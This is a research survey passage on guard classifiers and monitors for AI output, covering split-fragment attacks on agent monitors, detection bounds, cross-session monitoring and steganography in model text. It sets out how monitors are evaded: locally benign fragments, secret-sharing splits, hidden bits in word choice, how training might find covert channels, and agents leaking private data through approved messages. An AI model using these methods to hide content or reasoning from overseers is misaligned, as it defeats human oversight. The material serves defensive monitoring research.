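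On average, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.41%. Part of that average comes from a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built, and they trained SentGuard on the same kind of data. On WildGuardTest, which other researchers built, SentGuard flagged 88.7% within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, with similar false positive rates of 4.5% and 4.0%.

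SentGuard's overall false positive rate isn't comparable to the much lower 0.05% of Anthropic's system. SentGuard's rate comes from safety benchmarks, which contain many harmless replies on sensitive subjects, while Anthropic's comes from ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

Kavumba and colleagues count a flag as timely if it comes by the end of the harmful sentence, but a service that displays each token at once would already have shown the user most of that sentence. SentGuard avoids this by holding the sentence back. A service could combine the same kind of buffer with any of the other three guards.

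None of the generators in these tests had been trained against the guard that judged them, so the results measure how well the guards detect harm in replies from models that had not learned to evade them. Anthropic's tests are better evidence about deliberate evasion, although they relied on people rather than a training procedure to search for ways to evade detection.

### Deployment in late 2026

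Anthropic still relies on such safeguards for its strongest public model. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for approved organisations.

The two-stage design also appears to be in use. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes the cybersecurity safeguards of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, as a probe that screens activations in all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a trained classifier. Cunningham and colleagues describe a cascade that OpenAI has used, in which a fast first classifier only determines whether the content is about biology.

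Anthropic set the newer safeguards cautiously. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and these safeguards cover cybersecurity as well as weapons. When a safeguard triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, so false positives disrupted users less than refusals would have.

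Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. But the company kept a wide safety margin because of the model's greater cybersecurity skills, and expected the classifiers to still block some harmless uses. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Anthropic also updates its classifiers when someone finds a way around them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That is a good result against a known technique, but it doesn't measure how the classifier would do against a method that nobody has yet found, by hand or through training.

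## When no single segment carries the harm

Adding up scores helps only if the separate segments show some sign of harm that the classifier can detect. Hu and Wang study attacks in which the separate pieces show almost none. Several AI agents work on a shared task, and a final agent assembles their contributions and runs the result. An attacker controls the contributions, which Hu and Wang call fragments. A monitor checks each fragment separately, much as a segment filter checks segments. No fragment steals login credentials by itself, but the assembled program does.

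### Local benignness and statistical distance

An attack is locally benign if every fragment is harmless in the form the monitor receives, but the assembled whole is harmful. Splitting alone doesn't guarantee this, because a fragment may still contain a suspicious command. Even the fragments of a locally benign attack may differ from ordinary text in ways a monitor could be trained to detect. For example, if a reply splits the secret name Blue Heron in two, neither half reveals the name, but a filter might flag a sentence that breaks off after a colour.

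Total variation distance measures how much such differences could help. It is the largest gap between two groups of texts in how often any one property, or combination of properties, occurs. The distance is 0 if the groups are statistically identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

Suppose 20% of harmless fragments and 25% of harmful ones contain a number, and the groups are otherwise alike. The distance is then 0.05. A filter that flags every fragment with a number catches 25% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, an advantage of five percentage points. No other filter can have a larger advantage.

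### The local detection bound

This limit holds in general. Let P(x) be the probability of fragment x in an attack, Q(x) its probability in harmless traffic, and φ(x) the probability that the monitor flags it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful fragments that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones. Their difference is

TPR − FPR = Σ φ(x) × [P(x) − Q(x)]

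where the sum runs over all possible fragments. Leaving out the fragments for which P(x) is smaller than Q(x) removes only negative terms, so the sum can't fall. Replacing φ(x) by 1 in the remaining terms can't lower it either, since a probability is never more than 1. What remains is the total variation distance, so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so the limit also applies to more capable classifiers. The inequality is standard. For example, *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to detectors of AI-written text.

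With a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%, a monitor can catch at most 6% of harmful fragments. It reaches 6% only if the difference lies in features that harmless text almost never has. In the example with numbers, a filter with the same false positive rate could flag only one in twenty of the fragments that contain a number, and would catch 1.25% of all harmful fragments.

A service may stop the whole reply as soon as one segment triggers an alarm. Hu and Wang show that the chance of catching an attack is then at most the sum of the limits for its fragments, which is 18% for three fragments with these numbers. The table assumes that alarms are independent and that the filter always reaches these limits.

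| Segments in the reply | Harmful replies caught, distance 0.05 | Harmful replies caught, distance 0 | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 62.8% | 14.9% | 14.9% |

If the distance is exactly zero, a filter that checks more segments to catch more harmful replies will also stop harmless ones at the same rate. But even a small distance can add up to a useful signal over a long reply.

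If a generator in training received a penalty λ whenever the filter stopped its reply, the average penalty for a harmful reply of 16 segments at distance 0.05 would be 0.63λ. The average would fall to 0.15λ if the segments were statistically identical to harmless ones, so training would favour segments that look more ordinary.

### Secret sharing as the limiting case

Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, is an exact example of pieces that reveal nothing separately. It divides a secret into shares so that it can be recovered only from a large enough group of them. *Private Weighted Sum Aggregation* (2020) describes a simple version with two shares. One share is a random number, and the other is the secret plus that number, with the sum wrapping around at a fixed limit.

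Suppose the secret is the digit 7 and the random digit is 5. The sum is 12, and the second share is its last digit, 2. Someone with both shares can subtract 5 from 2 to get -3, then add 10 to recover the 7. Someone with only the 2 learns nothing about the secret, because every secret digit has the same one in ten chance of producing a 2.

The total variation distance between the single shares of any two secrets is therefore 0, while the distance between the complete pairs is 1. For independent pieces, the distance between the complete sets can't exceed the sum of the distances for the separate pieces. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses this standard fact in a proof. Here that sum is 0, so all the information lies in how the two shares relate.

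A filter that reads several segments at once may still miss the forbidden content. *Communication Efficient Secret Sharing* (2015) defines schemes in which any group of shares up to a chosen size is statistically independent of the secret. Suppose each segment holds one share, recovery takes five shares, and any four reveal nothing. A filter that reads four segments at a time then gets no more information about the secret than one that reads a single segment.

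However, a share can be independent of the secret and still look unlike ordinary text. A filter can't recover the secret from a string of random digits, but it may well flag the digits as out of place in a recipe. To evade the filter completely, a generator would have to learn both to split the secret and to make the shares match the harmless text around them.

### What detectors caught in practice

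Hu and Wang tested real detectors on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks that reach AI agents through the data they read. The benchmark includes a trained detector. The results below are AUROC values, which give the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the check scored | AUROC |
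|---|---|
| Single fragments after plain splitting | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Single fragments of locally benign attacks | about 0.50 |
| The same fragments joined into one text | about 0.50 |
| How well the same fragments fit together | 1.000 |

Plain splitting left plenty of evidence for the detector, which reached an AUROC of 0.82. Hu and Wang derive from their bound that AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − ½TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups being compared, so TV was at least 0.40. When each fragment was harmless on its own, the detector gave the fragments almost the same average score as real harmless data (0.046 and 0.049).

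Joining the fragments didn't help because the detector still flagged nothing in the longer text. The successful check tested whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object. Hu and Wang built it to locate the evidence, so its perfect score doesn't predict how well a deployed monitor would do.

In their main test environment, they kept the assembled attack the same and varied how much of it a single fragment revealed. A statistical monitor that checked single fragments scored between 0.86 and 1.00 while the fragments contained clear clues, and between 0.60 and 0.71 once they read mostly like ordinary text. A monitor that followed paths from untrusted data to sensitive actions scored 1.00 while the path was visible and 0.50 once it was not.

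Hu and Wang also ran the complete attack 50 times with each of four language models as the agents. With no monitor, it succeeded in 58% to 100% of the runs, depending on the model. Monitors that checked one fragment at a time, set to a false positive rate of 5%, stopped none of the locally benign attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A check that decoded the assembled fragments before the program ran stopped them all, but they had given it the family of codes the attacker used.

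Without that knowledge, monitors that saw all the fragments still blocked few attacks. On one of the models, a monitor that read all the fragments without decoding them blocked none of 50 attacks. A language model that tried to reconstruct the hidden program blocked 6, and AgentDojo's detector, which read the full record, blocked 10. These attacks encoded the content as well as spreading it out, so the failures don't show that a whole-text check, such as an exchange classifier, would miss content spread out in plain language.

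### Limits of the experiments

Hu and Wang used three fragments in their main experiments, but the result depended on the number. When they used ten, a monitor of single fragments detected 90% of the attacks, with an AUROC of 0.972. With two, three or five fragments in the same test, the monitor missed the attacks and its AUROC was 0, which means that it rated every attack as less suspicious than every harmless run. Reversing its scores would have separated the two groups perfectly.

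A similar problem affects another test, in which each fragment contained a continuous piece of program code. The statistical monitor performed at chance, but a simple check for code in single fragments scored 1.000. A detector's failure is therefore weak evidence that the fragments are indistinguishable from harmless text. The bound is certain, but it is unclear how often real attacks come close to a distance of zero.

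High scores can mislead too. On R-Judge, a benchmark for judging the safety of agents' actions, Hu and Wang found that a classifier that used only the length of each record reached an AUROC of 0.940. Its AUROC fell to chance when they matched the lengths of the attacks to those of harmless records.

The payloads were programs, which have a structure that a monitor can recognise after assembly. A monitor trained only on harmless examples detected attacks in assembled code with an average AUROC of 0.874, but it caught only 25% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. A version that ignored formatting scored 0.956 on code but 0.406, which is below chance, on a harmful instruction in ordinary language. Most forbidden content in a chatbot's reply would also be in ordinary language.

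Most importantly, an attacker who knew how the fragments would be assembled designed them, and no generator learned from the monitor's verdicts. The experiments show that suitable fragments exist for some payloads, but not that trial and error would find them. An outsider doesn't always need to design the messages deliberately, though. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that some frontier agents passed private information through messages that a monitor without access to their history had approved one by one.

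### How well monitors use what they see

A monitor can also detect far less than the information it sees would allow. Xu (2026) measured this shortfall in *The Oversight Gap*, using an artificial test where the total variation distance was known exactly. In the test, an assistant that serves several customers states a personal detail, which belongs either to the customer who asked or to someone else. The monitor has to detect the leaks from a single transcript.

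When the leaked detail was as plausible as the correct one, the distance was 0 and nine language models performed at chance, as the bound requires. When the leaked detail was the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, the distance was 1, and a 20-line program detected every leak without a false alarm. The nine models averaged 60.9% accuracy in this case, where guessing would give 50%. Telling them to check whether the value suited the question raised the average to 83.8%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far behind those of late 2026, so the gap between the models and the program may have narrowed since.

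More context usually helps a monitor catch harmful tasks that a user splits into ordinary requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on 582 such tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that read only the assistant's current message caught 78.4% of the harmful conversations, while one that read the full history caught 95.6%. Most of these tasks therefore left evidence in at least one message, unlike the locally benign attacks.

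The monitor with the full history often flagged conversations too early. Its first flag came between the first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 17% of cases, compared with 33% for the monitor of single messages. Nearly all the full-history monitor's other first flags came before the first harmful step. An early flag still prevents the harm, but it may interrupt a conversation that would have ended safely. When Pramod and colleagues changed the ending so that the assistant refused at the first harmful step, monitors that focused on the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations with most of the models tested.

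Long texts cause a different problem. *LongGuard* (2026) found that, across 15 guard models, the share of unsafe texts caught fell steadily as the texts grew longer, mainly because harmless material diluted the harmful part. Checking the text in chunks restored detection, so a service has good reason to check short segments as well as the whole text.

### Monitoring across conversations

An attacker can also divide a task among separate conversations or accounts, so that even a monitor with the full history of each conversation sees only a part. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that keeps information from all of them. For each new request, it takes four steps:

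1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and assigns them to a cluster of similar material.
3. It checks whether the new score is high, or whether several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions have collected in the cluster.
4. If so, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the request.

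Only a small share of requests reaches the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks on cybersecurity tasks into simulated traffic and compared the system with an ordinary monitor that used the same language model. They counted a campaign (all the conversations that serve one attack) as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

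| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | with memory across conversations | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | with memory across conversations | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

At the higher volume of harmless traffic, the new monitor still missed about a third of the campaigns. It also raised a large number of false alarms. In an example from Brown and colleagues, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 400 harmless conversations, more than the number of harmful ones. Real traffic probably contains an even smaller share of attacks.

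Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that related requests sometimes landed in different clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

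The local detection bound also affects this design. A cluster triggers a review only after several of its requests receive at least moderate suspicion scores. If every request looked exactly like harmless traffic, attacks would trigger reviews no more often than ordinary requests on similar subjects, so the language model that could recognise the pattern would rarely be run on it.

A monitor with memory across conversations also needs to know which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that if a service can't link an attacker's requests to one another or distinguish them from similar harmless ones, no monitor of the request stream can keep both missed attacks and false refusals low against repeated attempts. Spreading content within a single reply doesn't create this difficulty, because the service knows the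 segments belong together. When the testers divided a task within one conversation, the monitor caught them in all 29 sessions.

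## How much ordinary text can hide, and who can read it

A service that knows which segments belong together can check them together, but this helps only if the complete text contains something the check can recognise. In principle, a model could choose its words so that an ordinary reply also carries a second message, which an observer wouldn't notice but a reader who knows the method could extract. This is called steganography. There is a mathematical limit on how many bits a reply can hide this way, and recent methods come very close to it. But people designed how these methods hide and extract messages, while a model in training would have to discover both steps.

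### Prisoners, wardens and relative entropy

Researchers studied hidden channels before language models existed. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the private data it works with. The program can signal through a covert channel, a route that nobody built to carry information, such as the load it puts on the computer. In 1984 Gustavus Simmons published the story that the field still uses. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every message they exchange, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent.

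Christian Cachin later proposed a measure of how innocent they look. Let P(x) be the probability of text x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability when the texts carry hidden messages. The relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The KL penalty in training uses the same measure. If D is 0, the two kinds of text are statistically identical, and the warden can only guess. If D is small, the warden can do little better than guess. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), so a relative entropy of 0.005 limits it to 0.05, the value in the earlier examples of the local detection bound.

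### Hiding a message in a choice of words

Suppose a model is about to write an adjective and gives "big", "large", "huge" and "vast" a probability of one quarter each. Normally, the software that runs the model draws one of them at random. A sender who controls the draw can instead use two bits of a secret message to pick the word, since two bits have four possible values. If the message looks like random bits, as a well-encrypted message does, each word still appears a quarter of the time.

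The options needn't be equally likely. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the four words can stand for 0, 10, 110 and 111. They then carry one, two, three and three bits, and random message bits still produce each word with its usual frequency. The average is 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of the choice:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

The entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about the next word before seeing it. On average, the word can't convey more information than that, so no method can hide more bits without changing the word frequencies. When only one word is plausible, there is almost no room to hide anything. Norelli and Bronstein report in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) that, in a sentence about the Roman invasion of Britain, a small Llama model gave "Caesar" a probability above 95% after "Gaius Julius".

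Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, applied this principle to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They treated the message as a number between 0 and 1 and used the model's probabilities to divide that range into slices, one for each possible next word. They then chose the word whose slice contained the number. The less likely a word is, the narrower its slice and the more it reveals about the number. Someone with the same model and the same opening text can reconstruct the slices and recover the message.

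The method hid about 4 bits per word when it left GPT-2's probabilities unaltered, and the relative entropy between its texts and GPT-2's normal output was only 0.00000004. But people accepted the sentences as readily as human writing only when the method hid about 1 bit per word, because GPT-2's more varied sentences often read badly. A warden who expects human writing could look for such sentences, but this wouldn't help an AI service, because its ordinary traffic is the model's own output.

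### How much fits in a reply

If each token has an entropy of 2 bits, 200 tokens can hide at most 400 bits. That is only 50 characters at 8 bits per character, but a much longer message fits if it is compressed first. Ziegler and colleagues used the same language model to compress the message and to write the cover text, and the cover text came out about as long as the original message.

Replies from current chat models can usually hide less than 2 bits per token, because the next token is often nearly certain. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, measured the entropy of replies from open models with about 7 billion parameters. Mistral's replies averaged 0.80 bits per token and Qwen2's 1.59, so 200 tokens could hide at most about 160 bits and 320 bits respectively.

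Pang and Bai also proved that a method can come very close to this limit. Their argument follows the list of messages that are still possible as the reader works through the text. A token with probability p leaves about a share p of the list. A token with probability 1/4 therefore rules out three quarters of the candidates and supplies 2 bits. Earlier methods often wasted part of this information because they tried to settle some bits at each token. Pang and Bai let the candidates remain ambiguous and identify the right one only at the end. They prove that the average number of hidden bits per token is at least

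(1 − K/M) × (H − √(λ/2ᴺ) / ln 2)

Here M is the length of the message, K is the number of extra bits needed to identify the right candidate, 2ᴺ is the maximum length of the list, and λ sets how small the chance of failure must be. With N = 20 and a failure rate of about one in a million, the term subtracted from H is about 0.005 bits. In the experiments, the method used 99% of the available information in Qwen2's replies and 98% in Mistral's, where seven earlier methods used between 40% and 87%.

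Pang and Bai prove that without the secret key, no observer with realistic computing power can tell the method's texts from the model's normal output. This explains why a detector trained on 1,000 texts with hidden messages and 1,000 without performed at about chance. Their result is in effect the zero-distance case of the local detection bound, and reading the whole reply instead of one segment doesn't help. However, the sender and reader need the same key, the same model and access to all its probabilities.

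Norelli and Bronstein hid one text inside another of the same length. This is possible because meaningful text is predictable and so contains few bits for its length. They compared texts that carried hidden messages with 1,000 real Reddit posts, all cut to 85 tokens, and used a model's probabilities to measure their plausibility. The texts with hidden messages fell within the range of the real posts, although on average they were less probable than the texts they concealed. Hiding a random 32-digit code produced broken sentences, because the code contains 128 bits that no model can predict. To recover the hidden text, the reader had to run the same model under identical numerical conditions, which can be difficult on a different type of graphics chip.

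### Small deviations add up

To disguise a message perfectly, a sender must know the exact probabilities of ordinary material. According to the survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), nobody knows these probabilities for photographs and other digital media, so every practical method leaves traces. A single short piece may contain too few traces to detect, but a long text or a large collection can contain enough.

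Suppose a writer chooses between a short and a long synonym at many places in a text. The long one appears half the time in ordinary text, but 60% of the time at places that carry a hidden bit. A warden counts the long synonyms and compares the excess over half with the normal random variation, which grows only with the square root of the number of places.

| Places in the text | Places with hidden bits | Expected excess | Normal variation (one standard deviation) | Excess in standard deviations |
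|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |

The sender can hide only twice as much in a text four times as long at the same risk of detection. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) uses the same ratio to illustrate the general law. If the sender instead hides four times as much, the excess doubles from two to four standard deviations. A warden who sets the threshold halfway would then be wrong about 2% of the time instead of 16%.

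A segment filter can't benefit from this. If it divides a text with 10,000 places into 100 segments, each segment has an expected excess of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. Judging each segment alone is hardly better than guessing, but adding up the evidence from all the segments separates the two kinds of text by two standard deviations. A payload spread thinly enough to pass the filter in every segment may therefore still be detectable in the whole reply, if a check counts the right feature.

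Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, sets out the general result, the square-root law. Let n be the number of elements in the cover, such as pixels or words, and m the size of the payload. If m grows faster than √n, a long enough cover allows a detector that is almost always right. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually becomes almost useless. The simple version of the proof makes three assumptions:

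- The elements of the cover are independent of one another.
- The payload alters each element independently of the others.
- Altered elements have different statistics from unaltered ones.

Ordinary language violates the first assumption because each word depends on those before it. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, extends the proof to covers in which each element depends on the previous one, which is closer to language but still much simpler. Ker adds that the sender and reader need a secret key at least proportional in size to the payload, since otherwise the warden can exploit the limited number of places where the message might be. In experiments reported in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), results from four detection methods closely matched the law across a range of payload and cover sizes.

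*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) notes that the square-root law depends on fairly restrictive assumptions, and that under others the safe payload grows in proportion to the cover. One exception is a sender who can write the cover instead of only altering it, as in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) and Pang and Bai's method. A language model also writes its own cover text, so the law protects a service only to the extent that hiding the message disturbs the model's usual choice of words.

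### Pooling evidence from many pieces

The same problem arises when a sender spreads a message across many files. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagined a criminal with a disk full of photographs, some of which contain parts of a hidden message. The police have an imperfect detector that estimates how much each photograph hides. If they act on every positive result, they will accuse innocent people, so they need to combine the results into one verdict on the whole collection.

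Ker compared several ways to combine a detector's estimates from many photographs, running tens of millions of simulated tests with photographs drawn from a set of 14,000. Some methods counted the photographs with an estimate above zero, while others averaged the estimates or used a more elaborate statistical test. For detectors whose errors are not too extreme, the safe payload grew with the square root of the number of photographs.

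The experiments agree closely with this. Detection was poor when the message filled 1% of the total capacity of 10 photographs, 0.3% of the capacity of 100, or 0.1% of the capacity of 1,000. In all three cases, the share multiplied by the square root of the number of photographs is about 0.03. For each share, detection improved rapidly when the collection was larger than the size given here.

Ker was surprised to find that spreading the message over every photograph was often not the safest choice for the sender. The safest choice depends on the pooling rule, which combines the estimates from all the photographs. Counting positive estimates treats a full photograph the same as one with a slight trace, so this rule is weak against a message concentrated in a few files. The average depends only on the total amount hidden, however the sender divides it. A service that combines segment scores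 therefore needs more than one rule, or it may catch thinly spread content but miss concentrated content.

Pooling also magnifies small errors in the detector. On some kinds of photograph, Ker's detector overestimated the hidden payload by 0.5% of capacity. That hardly matters for a single file, but across a large collection it looks like a small payload in every file, and it caused many false alarms in the combined detectors. Training the detector on the right kind of photograph removed the error. A service that adds up scores over long replies would also have to calibrate its classifier for each kind of text.

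Pooled detection still typically works in two stages. *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) describes a detector that scores each object separately and a second function that combines the scores, much as a streaming guard combines its own.

### A hidden message needs a reader

An ordinary chatbot user has neither the secret key nor the model's probabilities. A model that learned a private code would therefore hide the content from the user as well as from the filter. As with spreading, training would reward the code only if something that affects the reward could read it.

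Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use this difference between readers to detect hidden messages. They give the same task to an informed reader and to a monitor of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each attempts the task with and without the suspicious text. If R₁ and R₀ are the reader's scores with and without it, and S₁ and S₀ are the monitor's, then

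steganographic gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

Dividing this by the reader's gain, R₁ − R₀, gives a normalised gap, which is 0 if the text helps the reader and the monitor equally and 1 if it helps only the reader. In one test with models that had learned substitute words in training, the text raised the reader's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A monitor that knew some of the substitutes gained 37 points, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. With a monitor that knew none of them, the normalised gap was 0.92.

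Cachin's measure requires the probabilities of innocent text, and nobody has a reliable sample of innocent written reasoning from a model. The steganographic gap doesn't require such a sample. It can also reveal a message in text that is statistically identical to innocent text, because it measures what the reader can do with the text, not how the text looks.

The gap for a given text depends on how long the monitor can reason and on the task. When Anwar and colleagues gave the monitor more time to reason, it worked out more of the code and the gap shrank. They encoded the words in solutions to mathematical problems but left the numbers readable. A monitor could still answer the problems from the numbers, so the gap for that task was close to zero. The gap was much larger for detecting whether the solution mentioned being in a test, because that task depended on the words. A small gap on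 one task is therefore no evidence that the text hides nothing else.

The measure also doesn't detect indirect messages that any capable reader can understand. Anwar and colleagues used RL to train a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone according to the applicant's nationality, with a penalty for mentioning nationality openly. The summaries predicted the biased loan decisions with 88% accuracy, but the original model could read the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. If a model spread forbidden content in plain language across several segments, a monitor that saw only one segment would probably show a large gap, while one that read the whole reply might show none. Comparing the two gaps would distinguish spreading from encoding, though Anwar and colleagues didn't run such a test.

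The paper lists three conditions for using the measure. The defender must be able to capture the text and replay it to both readers, test their responses safely, and see the effect during the test. A model's written reasoning meets all three conditions, but a reply to a person who knows the code does not, because the defender can't use that person as the informed reader.

### Paraphrasing and its limits

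A service that can't find a hidden message may still be able to destroy it. In 2023 Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing as a defence against models that encode their reasoning. Another model rewrites the text, keeping the meaning but replacing many of the words. Paraphrasing easily disrupts designed schemes that approach the entropy limit, because their readers need the exact original tokens.

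Text can usually hold much less hidden information if the message must survive editing. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text's origin. Even the most efficient edit-resistant watermarks carry about one bit per block of text, and a block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. At Qwen2's measured entropy, that is about 80 tokens per bit.

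A paraphrase has to preserve meaning, so it tends to preserve a message that depends on meaning. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, had a model rewrite sentences so that each suggested one of eight colours, or 3 bits. Another model identified the right colour 95.7% of the time before paraphrasing and 54.8% of the time after, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The estimated capacity fell from about 39 to 14 bits per kilobyte of text. Models from the same family wrote, paraphrased and read the sentences, which may have made the code easier to recover.

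Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to close the steganographic gap, penalizing it if the informed reader's answer changed. In a simple coin-flip task, it nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden content readable to the monitor. This is better for a defender than deleting the content, because the monitor can then check it. The training required access to an informed reader. The task also had only two possible answers, so a reply with richer content would be a harder test.

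Paraphrasing can also help detect encoded reasoning. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading developer that had publicly reported testing for it by April 2026. Anthropic trained one copy of a base model on an RL-trained model's original reasoning and another copy on paraphrases of that reasoning. If the first copy performed better, the exact wording might have carried useful information, but the paraphrases could also have lost legitimate steps. If the two copies performed equally well, the paraphrases could have kept the code, or the base model could have had too few examples to learn to read it.

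Shportko got a weaker signal from statistical detectors. A score that compares how improbable a text is under two related models was higher, on average, for the sentences with hidden colours than for their paraphrases. The difference was far too consistent over 300 pairs to be chance, but paraphrasing lowered the score in only 63.3% of them, so a service couldn't rely on it to judge a single reply. Other detectors read a model's internal activations. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, restored detection of this kind in all five models they tested by using test prompts that left little freedom of wording.

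### Checking replies against recorded randomness

Rinberg and colleagues remove the freedom that the designed schemes depend on. They consider an attacker who controls the server running a model and wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it, by hiding them in replies to users. The attacker replaces random draws with chosen ones, as in the example of the four adjectives.

The defence is to fix the random numbers in advance by recording the seed, the starting value from which software generates them. A separate trusted server then runs the same model on the same text and checks whether each token is the one the recorded randomness should have produced. Checking a finished text is much faster than writing it, because the trusted server doesn't have to generate the tokens one at a time.

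If both servers calculated identically, the attacker would have no choice of tokens and could hide no information. In practice, small differences in arithmetic sometimes change which token is selected, so the check has to accept some tokens that were nearly selected. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, with a false positive rate below 1%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

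This protects strongly against interference with the draw, but Rinberg and colleagues state that it doesn't cover a model whose own intended behaviour reveals information. The trusted server runs the same model, so if training had taught the model to spread or encode content, the check would reproduce that behaviour and approve it. Inference verification can therefore rule out a compromised server as the cause of a hidden message, but not the model's training.

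### What training would have to discover

A model in training has less control than the senders in these schemes, because it only sets the probabilities and separate software samples from them. To convey a particular hidden message, it has to make replies that contain the message more likely.

If the reader uses a fixed code, the original model's replies decode to the right 20-bit message only by chance, about once in a million times. The KL penalty for such a message is therefore about as large as for the one-in-a-million reply in the earlier calculation. Because the penalty compares the trained and original models' probabilities, it can be high even when the text looks normal. But training changes a model in many other ways, so a high penalty doesn't show that the model has learned a code.

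Discovering a hidden channel is a greater obstacle for RL than the penalty. A 160-bit message would fill a 200-token reply from Mistral, but the chance of producing a particular one at random is less than one in 10⁴⁸. Training could reach such a message only through partial successes that already earned some reward. A summary's tone, by contrast, carries about one bit, so random variation produces the right tone about half the time. If RL finds a hidden channel, its first messages will probably carry far fewer bits than the text could hold.

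The writer and the reader also have to arrive at the same code. This is difficult because the writer gains nothing from a new code until the reader can interpret it, and the reader has no reason to learn a code that nobody uses. It is easier when a model reads its own earlier text, because the same weights do the writing and the reading. Similar models may share some of this advantage. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on thousands of examples to write in a cipher, and monitors based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden content than monitors based on the newer GPT-5. A copy of the generator may therefore be a good monitor.

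Without such training, current models have only limited ability to hide and recover messages, even when someone explains the code. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. For each text, the model received a short message to hide, an ordinary writing task and one of six encoding rules. Two rules specified exactly where the letters of the message should go. Under the simpler one, Gemini placed every letter correctly in 374 of 400 texts, Claude in 221 and GPT in 210. Under the harder one, GPT succeeded in only 17, mostly because its texts were too short.

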